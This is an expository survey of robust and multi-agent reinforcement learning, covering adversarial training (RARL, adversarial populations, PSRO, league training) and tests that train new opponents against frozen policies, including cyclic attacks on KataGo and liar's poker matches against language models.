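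When the players' interests are more general, the guarantee also depends on what the other players do. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust equilibrium by letting one player deviate while the others keep to their policies. Suppose the drivers in chicken are at the equilibrium where the first stays on course and the second swerves. If the second driver also stays on course, the first gets 0 instead of 7, even if the first driver's uncertainty set includes every possible condition of the road.

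Farhat and colleagues motivate these games with the danger of chain reactions, where a small change in the environment can make one agent behave differently, which makes others adapt, which then affects the first agent again. The definition of a robust equilibrium covers only part of this danger, because it takes the worst case over transition probabilities while holding every policy fixed, and these policies depend only on the current state and time. If the drivers discover the road is icier than usual and change how they drive, they are no longer following the equilibrium policies.

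Learning such equilibria can also take a lot of data. Farhat and colleagues prove that regret can grow as the square root of the product of the number of episodes and the number of joint actions, even when practice covers all the relevant states. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions, so the average loss per episode might become small only after millions of episodes. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, replace this dependence on the number of joint actions with a measure of how well errors in familiar situations predict errors elsewhere. The measure can be far smaller than the number of joint actions if similar situations share a structure that the learner can represent. In their experiments, the policies held up substantially better than non-robust ones when the transition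 probabilities changed. This supports the method's handling of uncertain dynamics but doesn't show how the policies would do against co-players who abandoned the equilibrium.

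## Training against a learned adversary

Solving the robust Bellman equation state by state is impractical for a walking robot, whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Developers can instead train a second agent to act as nature. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of this method, usually called RARL. Researchers have since improved on it but still use it as a baseline.

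### Forces that stand in for modelling errors

A robot trained in simulation may later walk on a floor with more friction than the simulated one. The extra friction acts much like an extra force on its feet, against the direction of motion. Pinto and colleagues therefore let an adversary push the robot during training, rather than trying to list every physical quantity that the simulator might have wrong. They hope that a policy that copes with the pushes will also cope with modelling errors.

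The robot, called the protagonist, and the adversary play a zero-sum Markov game. Both observe the state at each step and act at the same time, and the adversary's reward is minus the protagonist's. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary's policy fixed and improve the protagonist's for several updates.
2. Hold the protagonist's policy fixed and improve the adversary's.

The designer decides where the adversary can push and how hard. If the limit on the force is zero, training is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task, and training becomes unstable.

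Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. Results in reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the random starting point, so they trained 50 policies for each task. The table gives the reward of the best policy from each method when nothing disturbs the robot.

| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | Ordinary training | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum balanced on a cart | Centre of the pendulum | 1000 | 1000 |
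| Half-cheetah (two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
| Swimmer (three links in a fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

### Changed bodies and new adversaries

Pinto and colleagues also tested the policies after changing the robots' mass or the friction. When friction differed from its training value, the ordinary policies lost much of their reward and the RARL policies lost less. When mass and friction varied together for the hopper and the half-cheetah, the RARL policies earned more for most combinations. These tests measure distributional robustness, since mass and friction don't change in response to the policy. The results also support the idea behind the method, because training against pushes made the policies more robust to changes in mass and friction.

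In a separate test, Pinto and colleagues froze the trained policies and then trained a new adversary to disturb each one. RARL policies again did better than ordinary ones. Because the adversary learned in response to the finished policy, this test does measure strategic robustness, but only against the kind of force used in the protagonist's training. The ordinary policies were trained without an adversary, so outperforming them doesn't show how close RARL came to the value of the game. A better-trained test adversary might also have reduced performance further.

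Later work often reports both kinds of test. *UACER* (2025), for example, evaluates policies across a range of masses and friction coefficients without an adversary and then trains a dedicated adversary against the final frozen policy.

### What a single adversary can miss

A Nash equilibrium would protect the protagonist against every permitted force, but alternating updates may never reach one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that walks east while an adversary makes the wind blow from the north or the south.

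Let the wind $w$ be 1 from the north and −1 from the south. The robot leans into the wind by an amount $a$ and incurs a loss of $(w-a)^2$. Against a north wind, its best response is $a = 1$, which gives zero loss. The adversary's best response is then a south wind, which raises the loss to 4. The robot learns to lean the other way, the adversary changes the wind again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Whenever training stops, the robot is leaning one way and a new adversary can inflict a loss of 4, whereas the loss from standing upright ($a = 0$) would never exceed 1.

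Vinitsky and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated robots. They trained several pairs of agent and adversary from different random starting points, then swapped the adversaries. Each agent earned a high reward against its own adversary but did very badly against those from other runs. A developer who looked only at the final training rewards would have thought these agents were robust.

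A high reward can also mean that the adversary learned badly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) point out that an adversary trained in small steps can get stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to its attack do no more harm, but a completely different attack would.

Conversely, the adversary can come to dominate the controller, as happened with one training method for wind-farm controllers in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026). According to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), RARL can be unstable even in linear quadratic regulation, a textbook control problem with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. *Enforcing robust control guarantees within neural network policies* (2020) reports RARL controllers that performed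 well under the original dynamics but became unstable under adversarial disturbances within the permitted limits. Controllers with built-in stability guarantees stayed stable under the same conditions. In experiments from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), several existing methods still produced fluctuating or slowly improving policies as the adversary grew stronger.

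Even with perfect training, any guarantee covers only the actions the designer allows the adversary, which play the same role as the uncertainty set in a robust MDP. In the experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues, the adversary adds its own commands to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. The adversary cannot imitate many changes in mass or friction this way, and an opponent that can block the robot's path or feint is even further from what the robot has practised against.

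### Several adversaries at once

Suppose the walking robot trains against two adversaries, one that always sends a north wind and one that always sends a south wind, with an equal chance of each. Its average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1-a)^2 = 1 + a^2,$$

so it learns to stand upright. Vinitsky and colleagues train robots on this principle. They draw one adversary at random for each episode, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The next table shows average rewards on eight held-out tests per robot, which combine high and low friction on different body parts.

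| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Domain randomisation did best on two robots and worst on the half-cheetah, where the policy specialised in low friction and did poorly in other conditions. Adding adversaries didn't always help. On the hopper, rewards stopped rising after three adversaries, possibly because total training was fixed and each adversary got a smaller share.

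These tests again measure distributional robustness. In the swap test, agents trained against three adversaries were also robust to adversaries from other runs. But those adversaries had learned to attack a different agent, so this test is easier than facing a new adversary trained against the agent itself.

It is also unclear what keeps a population of adversaries varied. If the walking robot leans even slightly to the north, a south wind is the best choice for both adversaries, and the population again has only one attack. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting points and noisy updates to keep the adversaries different, and say they have no compelling theoretical explanation of why several adversaries help.

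Dong and colleagues show that if a randomly drawn adversary has probability $p$ of being nearly as harmful as the worst one, then $m$ draws include such an adversary with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. With $p = 0.01$, 299 draws give a 95% chance. But this applies to one fixed policy, and $p$ could be far smaller than 0.01. They also argue that a carefully spaced set needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ adversaries to estimate the worst case to within $\varepsilon$. This looks too optimistic, because their theorem gives that number as a minimum size for the set, not a maximum. If adversaries can differ in ten independent ways, and each needs ten settings, covering every combination takes ten billion adversaries.

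The practical method also changes the objective, so that the protagonist maximises its average reward against the $k$ most harmful adversaries in the population. This prevents weak adversaries from raising the average and masking a serious problem, and it prevents a single implausible adversary from dominating training.

In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained policies against populations of opponents, then tested them against newly trained adversaries. One of their two games was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid try to hit each other with light beams. They trained policies for 25 million steps, froze them, and trained new attackers for up to 50 million steps. Against policies from ordinary self-play, attackers came out ahead after fewer than 15 million steps on average. Against a policy trained with 80 opponents, attackers needed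 almost twice as many steps. Training that policy took about 80 times as much computation as self-play, and attackers that kept training still eventually won on average.

The attackers' results against self-play policies got worse with long training, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to instability in the attackers' learning. An unstable attacker can make a policy look more robust than it is. In their other game, Simple Push, training against two opponents protected the policy as well as training against 16. They suggest this is because the game has only a few broad strategies, so the population size needed may depend more on the variety of strategies than on the number of states.

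### Restraining the adversary

Another remedy is to give the adversary a reason to use less force. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, have it maximise the ratio

$$\frac{\text{expected discounted cost to the controller}}{\text{expected discounted sum of squared forces}}.$$

Doubling every force quadruples the denominator, so it raises the ratio only if the controller's cost more than quadruples. The controller is still trained to minimise its cost, and the designer doesn't have to tune a separate penalty on force.

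Lee and Lee tested this on two balancing tasks, with 20 training runs per method. On a double pendulum under a constant sideways force of 4, their controller had a cost of 2.63 and let the pendulum fall in 8% of episodes. RARL had the lowest cost of the five main alternatives, 5.13, and the pendulum fell in at least 54% of episodes with every alternative. At a force of 6, beyond the training limit of 5, their controller's advantage was smaller, with a cost of 7.29 against 8.01. On a single pendulum, the new method did worse than RARL both without a disturbance and under the largest force.

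All of these tests used constant forces or changed masses, so they provide little evidence about strategic robustness. The ratio may even reduce it, because an adversary that economises on force may leave out strong attacks that a real opponent, with no reason to economise, would use. Lee and Lee note that their objective has no formal guarantee.

### Choosing among policies during use

A single policy built for the worst case can be needlessly cautious when nobody attacks. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduce PROTECTED, a method that trains a small set of policies and chooses among them during use. Their attacker falsifies the agent's observations within fixed limits.

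The set should contain only non-dominated policies, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose a fast gait earns 6 without an attack and 2 under attack, while a cautious gait earns 4 either way. A third gait that earns 4.5 and 2.5 is dominated, since choosing between the first two with equal probability earns 5 and 3 on average. PROTECTED builds its set by repeatedly searching for the new policy and attacker that maximize the new policy's advantage over the best existing policy against that attacker. It stops when this advantage is small enough.

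During use, it draws a policy before each episode and gives more weight to those that have earned more, while continuing to randomise. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, its expected regret per episode is at most

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{T}} + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the most that a policy outside the set could add against any attacker. For five policies and 800 episodes, the first term is 20% of the maximum return. In practice, the method identified the best policy within 800 episodes in the trials against unknown fixed attackers.

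The bound holds even if the attacker changes its behaviour between episodes, so it provides a limited form of strategic robustness. The agent's average payoff is at least what the best mixture of its policies could guarantee, minus the average regret. But the bound covers only external regret, so in a general-sum game the method could still settle into mutual defection.

With five policies, PROTECTED scored 5,803 on the walker under the strongest attack tested, compared with 2,722 for the best of three rival methods. Without an attack, it scored 6,319, compared with 4,178. However, it lost to a rival on the half-cheetah under one of the attacks, and training took about twice as long. A small set of policies won't always be enough. Liu, Deng and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies leaves a gap of at least 1/4, where $H$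 is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is over a million policies.

### A growing pool of best responses

The walking robot's training cycled because each adversary replaced the last. If the robot instead minimises its average loss against every wind so far, it leans by the average of those winds. Its successive leans might be 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on, which approach upright. This is fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the average of its opponent's past strategies (Karthikeyan and Pant, *DiffFP*, 2025).

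Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and other researchers introduced in 2017, also keeps old opponents but weights them differently. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes its steps:

1. Each player keeps a pool of policies, and the algorithm estimates how every policy does against every opposing one.
2. It solves the resulting matrix game, which gives each player a mixture over its pool.
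3. Each player trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its own pool.

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose both pools start with only rock. The best response is paper. Once the pools contain rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, and the best response to that is scissors. Once the pools contain all three actions, the equilibrium is to play each with equal probability.

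Low exploitability within a pool can give false confidence. In the middle stage, when the pool contains only rock and paper, always playing paper has zero exploitability within the pool, but in the full game an opponent with scissors wins every throw. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) states the general result that exploitability in the full game equals exploitability within the pool plus a gap that depends on the best response outside it. Measuring the gap requires an exact best response or one with a known margin of error. Ordinary reinforcement learning usually produces neither.

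The same stage shows how a new policy can be too narrow. Scissors was a best response to a mixture that was all paper, but it loses to the rock still in the pool. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) suggests that this is common, because the equilibrium mixture often puts most of its weight on the newest policy. Karthikeyan and Pant note that in large games, limited training budgets force developers to cut each best response short, so the pool fills up with under-trained policies.

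DeepMind used a more elaborate pool, called a league, to train AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes three kinds of agent in the league. Main agents trained against themselves and frozen copies of all past players. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents, and league exploiters trained against all past players. DeepMind said in a statement quoted in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* that the exploiters' purpose was to expose the main agents' flaws, not to win as often as possible.

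*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. This is strong evidence that it played well against people, but the ranking reflects results against the opponents it happened to face. An opponent trained against the finished agent might have done much better.

### Sharing a resource with a free-rider

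League training can also protect a group of cooperating agents. *Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026) studies six agents that share a resource over 100 steps. In each step, every agent either claims the one available unit or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim, a fraction $c$ is wasted and they split the rest equally. If nobody claims, the unit goes to the agent that has received the least so far.

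A group that always yields is fair until a free-rider joins and claims everything. The cooperators can contest its claims. At $c = 0.5$, a cooperator that contests gets 0.25 instead of 0, and the free-rider gets 0.25 instead of 1. But contesting is wasteful when nobody is free-riding, so the cooperators have to infer from past claims whether someone is.

Savcı measures exploitability as the free-rider's share of everything delivered divided by its fair share, one-sixth. A factor of 1 is fair, and 6 means the free-rider took everything. The table compares cooperators trained against a static adversary that always claims with cooperators trained against a league of learned free-riders. In the first two rows, the test opponent is a fresh adversary, trained after the cooperators' policy was frozen. In the last row, it is a script that always claims.

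| Training, then test opponent | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.7$ | $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static adversary, then trained free-rider | 1.90 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.24 |
| League, then trained free-rider | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.51 | 1.20 |
| League, then always-claiming script | 1.28 | 1.72 | 2.29 | 3.93 |

League training clearly beat training against the static adversary, but the league itself may not have been the reason. At the two lower levels of waste, Savcı couldn't distinguish the league's results from those of training against one free-rider that learned alongside the cooperators, or against a population of four. In this game, at least, having an adversary that learned was more important than having a large pool of adversaries.

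The trained free-rider in the last row may have found a better attack than the script despite its lower factor, because the factor measures a share of the total delivered, not an amount. At $c = 0.9$, suppose the script claims alone for four steps and one cooperator then contests every claim. The script gets $4 + 96 \times 0.05 = 8.8$ units out of 13.6, which is a factor of about 3.9. The trained free-rider's factor is only 1.20, or a fifth of the total, but the group delivered 96% of the resource in that test, so it got about 19 units. It claimed almost nothing for the first three-quarters of the episode, then claimed often near the end, when there was little time left to punish it.

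So the script may be making itself worse off to take a larger share. Savcı describes the league's protection as deterrence, which works on a free-rider that responds to punishment but not on one that claims regardless of punishment. A test with a self-interested opponent would miss this weakness, even if that opponent had found its true best response.

When $c = 1$, contesting destroys the whole unit and gains the cooperator nothing. League-trained policies still allowed a factor of about 1.8 in this case, because they punished free-riders only some of the time. Hand-written rules such as tit-for-tat, applied to how often each agent had claimed, held this factor at exactly 1 for both trained and still-learning free-riders. But Savcı designed those rules for a known threat and tuned the threshold for what counts as free-riding. Permanent punishment would also waste resources at lower values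 of $c$.

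## Testing a trained agent with a newly trained opponent

The most direct test of a policy's strategic robustness is to freeze it and train a new opponent against it, as Savcı did with learned free-riders. The test measures how often the new opponent beats the frozen policy and how much computation the opponent's training used. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) argues that freezing the policy is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it.

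The test gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the trained opponent may do less damage than a best response would. A low win rate for the opponent can mean that the policy is robust or that the opponent's training went badly.

In a game without draws where the players swap sides, the value is a 50% chance of winning. An opponent that wins 81% of games therefore shows that the policy is exploitable by at least 31 percentage points. An opponent that wins 42% doesn't show that the policy is exploitable, since a copy of the policy would win 50%. It can still reveal a weakness if it plays poorly against other opponents.

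### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues tested humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million steps. They trained adversaries against these robots for 20 million steps, under 3% as many. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

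To find out why the adversary was winning, the researchers hid its movements from the runner by fixing the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value. With this change, the runner did worse against the normal blocker, which now won 78% of the time, but beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary had been winning by influencing the runner through its observations rather than by physically blocking it.

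They also recorded activity inside the victims' neural networks and fitted a statistical model to the activity seen during play against a normal opponent. The adversaries produced the activity that this model rated least likely. An opponent that moved at random produced activity almost as unlikely, yet it won less than 1% of games against the runner. So unfamiliar observations alone did not beat the runner. The adversary had found particular observations that the runner responded to badly, and a test with random behaviour would have missed them.

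The attack worked less well in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than normal opponents did. It did even worse when both wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because a four-legged adversary has fewer joints to pose and so controls less of what its victim observes. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

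Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A runner retrained only on the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner retrained on both kept more of that skill, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. Newly trained adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. They won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining did make it harder to confuse.

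### A superhuman Go program

These robots were not very good at their games, so their lack of skill may have made them vulnerable. KataGo, by contrast, plays the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and win by controlling more of the board. KataGo is a program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Before each move, it searches through possible continuations, and the number of search steps, called visits, measures how much it searches.

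Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against frozen versions of KataGo. The adversaries had no access to KataGo's weights, but they could query its network on any position and used it to predict KataGo's replies during their own search. A new network learns little from a strong opponent because it loses almost every game, so training started with early versions of KataGo that did no search and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

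The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then blocked this strategy with a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained another adversary.

The second adversary got KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won over 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games.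 The adversary's training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

Yet amateurs could beat this adversary. A program that beats KataGo might simply be a stronger player, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human players beat the adversary. Such a cycle shows that the adversary has found a specific weakness. Timbers and colleagues had already beaten a copy of AlphaZero in a similar test, winning 65% of games when the copy used 800 visits, but it was not as clearly superhuman as KataGo.

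Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from records of the adversary's games and, without computer help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained adversaries.

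KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022. A small share of self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, started from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The resulting networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But the researchers then trained that adversary further against a defended network, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, and the adversary's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. Its new strategy differed only slightly from the old one.

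Another adversary exploited a different weakness, using what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason and then couldn't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and a recent cyclic attack to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary, which won 56% of games against the May network at 65,536 visits.

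The second defence was iterated training. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and did this nine times. Each version of KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. At 256 visits, each version soon beat the adversary it was training against in over 95% of games, and it usually beat all earlier adversaries too. But the ninth adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

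This ninth adversary had developed through all nine rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained another adversary from an early checkpoint of the original attack, without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. It also learned a cyclic attack, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's computation.

The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one by self-play until it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original adversary, which had not been trained against this network,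 won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The table gives results at different levels of search by KataGo. The last column compares the adversary's total training computation with the defender's.

| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's win rate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million | 10% |
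| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Second separately trained cyclic | 91% at 512, 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
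| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The first figure in the last column is lower than the original 14% because Tseng and colleagues revised the estimate of KataGo's training computation. All these figures include the training of any earlier adversary that the new one started from. Someone who already has the earlier adversary needs much less computation. The attack on the May 2024 network took only 293 additional GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), about 0.7% of the 41,511 used to train the network. The proportion was much higher for the transformer, which had only 563 GPU-days of training and took about 409 additional GPU-days to attack.

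### What the defences achieved

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. Both kinds of adversarial training almost eliminated losses to attacks that KataGo had trained against. The two separately trained adversaries won most games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, whereas the original attack on undefended KataGo still worked at 10 million visits. But the nine-round version was no harder to attack at low search levels. The first separately trained adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

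The low win rates at 4,096 visits are also weak evidence of robustness, because training an adversary can fail for reasons unrelated to the defender. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. The ninth adversary beat all of those versions, even at high levels of search, so the earlier failures did not show that the versions were robust. The original adversary had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search.

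Training for robustness also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original KataGo won 66% of games against the nine-round version when both programs used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues had devoted more training games to the adversary than KataGo's developer did, accepting some loss of strength.

### Why new attacks keep working

The transformer result suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side can attack a ring, building one never loses a game, so training doesn't teach the program that rings are dangerous. This is the kind of coverage gap described earlier.

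Self-play can explain how the weakness arose, but not why it survived training on so many examples of the attack. The adversaries in the nine rounds all used rings, but the size and position of the group inside varied. An amateur who knows how to beat one version can beat almost all of them by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured. KataGo seems to have learned each version more or less separately. If so, each example corrects only a small part of the weakness that self-play left, and an adversary can find another part.

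In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, one reader proposed a different explanation for the gift attack and the first separately trained adversary. These attacks may delay the disaster until it is too many moves ahead for the network to foresee. This would explain why they fail against deeper search. It fits the original cyclic attack less well, since that attack still won most games at 10 million visits.

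The experiments can't fully separate these explanations, because every program in them combined a deep neural network with self-play. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying either methods that keep a varied pool of opponents, such as PSRO, or the algorithm behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. If a Go program trained in one of these ways handled rings well, that would be evidence that self-play causes the weakness.

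### Does the cost of an attack matter more than its existence?

A critic could object that researchers were bound to find an exploit in KataGo. Wang, Gleave and colleagues themselves point out that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so every program must have weak spots. On this view, the useful question is how much effort it takes to find one.

Tseng and colleagues turn this into a measure of robustness. It is the least training computation an adversary needs to win a given share of games without using more computation per move than its victim. A successful attack gives only an upper bound on this amount, because another attack might need less computation. The computation used to train the victim is another upper bound for a win rate of 50%, since anyone could repeat the training and obtain an equally strong player.

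By this measure, the defences helped. At 4,096 visits, the attack on undefended KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days and won 97% of games. The attack on the May 2024 network took about 3,700 and won 75%, and the ninth-round attack took about 7,300 and won 59%.

The defender may also be able to respond with less compute than the attacker needs. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer who updates a program often, and doesn't let outsiders query its network freely, could make each new attack take a lot of compute and work only until the next update. This is a good argument when a few losses before each update do little harm.

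The effort needed to find an exploit protects a policy less when a single loss is serious or when attackers can share what they find. The first attacker has to search for an exploit, but the Go expert needed only game records to use it. Better methods can also reduce the effort. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for a varied set of situations in which a fixed policy does badly, without training an adversary. An opponent may not be able to bring those situations about, however.

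### Street Fighter

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, applied the same test to the video game Street Fighter II. Ding trained agents with several methods, froze the best agent from each method, and trained a new opponent against each frozen agent until the opponent stopped improving. The new opponents won between 88% and 100% of matches.

League training, the method used for AlphaStar, barely helped in this test. Ding used the Elo system from chess to rate the agents on their results against one another and the game's built-in opponents. Among agents playing on the left of the screen, the best league-trained agent scored 1,682 and the best agent from simple independent training scored 1,082. With a 600-point gap, the stronger player would be expected to win about 97% of the time. Yet newly trained opponents beat the league-trained agent 94% of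 the time and the independently trained agent 96% of the time. League training had used about 14 times as many training steps as independent training.

These agents were much weaker at their game than KataGo is at Go. When playing on the right side of the screen, even the best league-trained agent was rated below the built-in opponent. So some of the new opponents may have won by playing better in general, without finding a specific weakness. But human players also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and using well-timed low kicks.

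### Liar's poker and language models

A newly trained opponent can also find much smaller weaknesses. In liar's poker, each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. After a bid such as "four 2s", the other players must challenge it or bid higher. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent called Solly by self-play, using an algorithm designed to approach a Nash equilibrium in two-player games. In the smallest version of the game, each player has three digits from 1 to 3.

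Solly won 48% of 100 two-player hands against elite human players. Against an opponent trained to exploit it, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands and lost an average of 12 units per 100 hands, where the loser of each hand pays one unit. A weakness of this size could easily have gone unnoticed in the human matches, because their standard error was 10 units per 100 hands. Giving the exploiting opponent a larger network didn't improve its results, but another training method might.

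Dewey and colleagues also tested two language models from OpenAI. Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, a reasoning model. Both models mostly bid according to the probabilities and assumed that Solly wasn't bluffing, and neither seemed to look through the history of play for habits to exploit. Solly had not trained against them, so these results are only a lower bound on how often an opponent trained to beat them could win.

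The researchers then gave a range of newer language models the action probabilities that Solly would use in their position. Most improved, and some beat Solly. A model that copied Solly's policy exactly should only break even against it, so Dewey and colleagues credit the gain to the models' own reasoning. If they are right, giving a language model access to a policy could be an easy way to look for improvements on it.

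The trained opponent's low score in this test is less reassuring with three players, because the test allows only one player to adapt. A policy that no single opponent could exploit might still lose to two opponents whose strategies help each other. An opponent trained against two copies of Solly earned about 0.25 units per round out of a maximum of 2, compared with about 1 against an early version. But when Solly played against two copies of o3, one copy gained 15 units per 100 hands, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues attribute this to a kind of accidental collusion, since both copies bid in the same predictable way and each could infer the other's hand from its bids.

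In games with shared rewards, we learn almost nothing from the plain test, because an adversary can always sabotage the game for both players. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports an experiment in which every policy scored zero because the adversary collected no coins.

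## Partners who adapt and the limits of worst-case training

If an adversary can sabotage a shared task, every policy gets the same low score, so the adversary is of little use in training or testing. Worst-case training for cooperation therefore has to limit the adversary, and what the agent learns depends on the limit.

### Self-sabotage

Suppose two movers are carrying a sofa and each must choose the left or right door. Both get 1 if they choose the same door and 0 if they don't. One of them, the partner, can also drop the sofa, in which case both get −1. Lauffer and colleagues use a game with this structure in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*.

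| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right | Partner drops the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent goes right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A partner trained to minimise the agent's reward always drops the sofa. Every policy then achieves the security value of −1, so the agent learns nothing about doors. Lauffer and colleagues call this self-sabotage, because the partner acts against its own interests in the game. The problem doesn't arise in a zero-sum game, where hurting the agent is in the opponent's interest.

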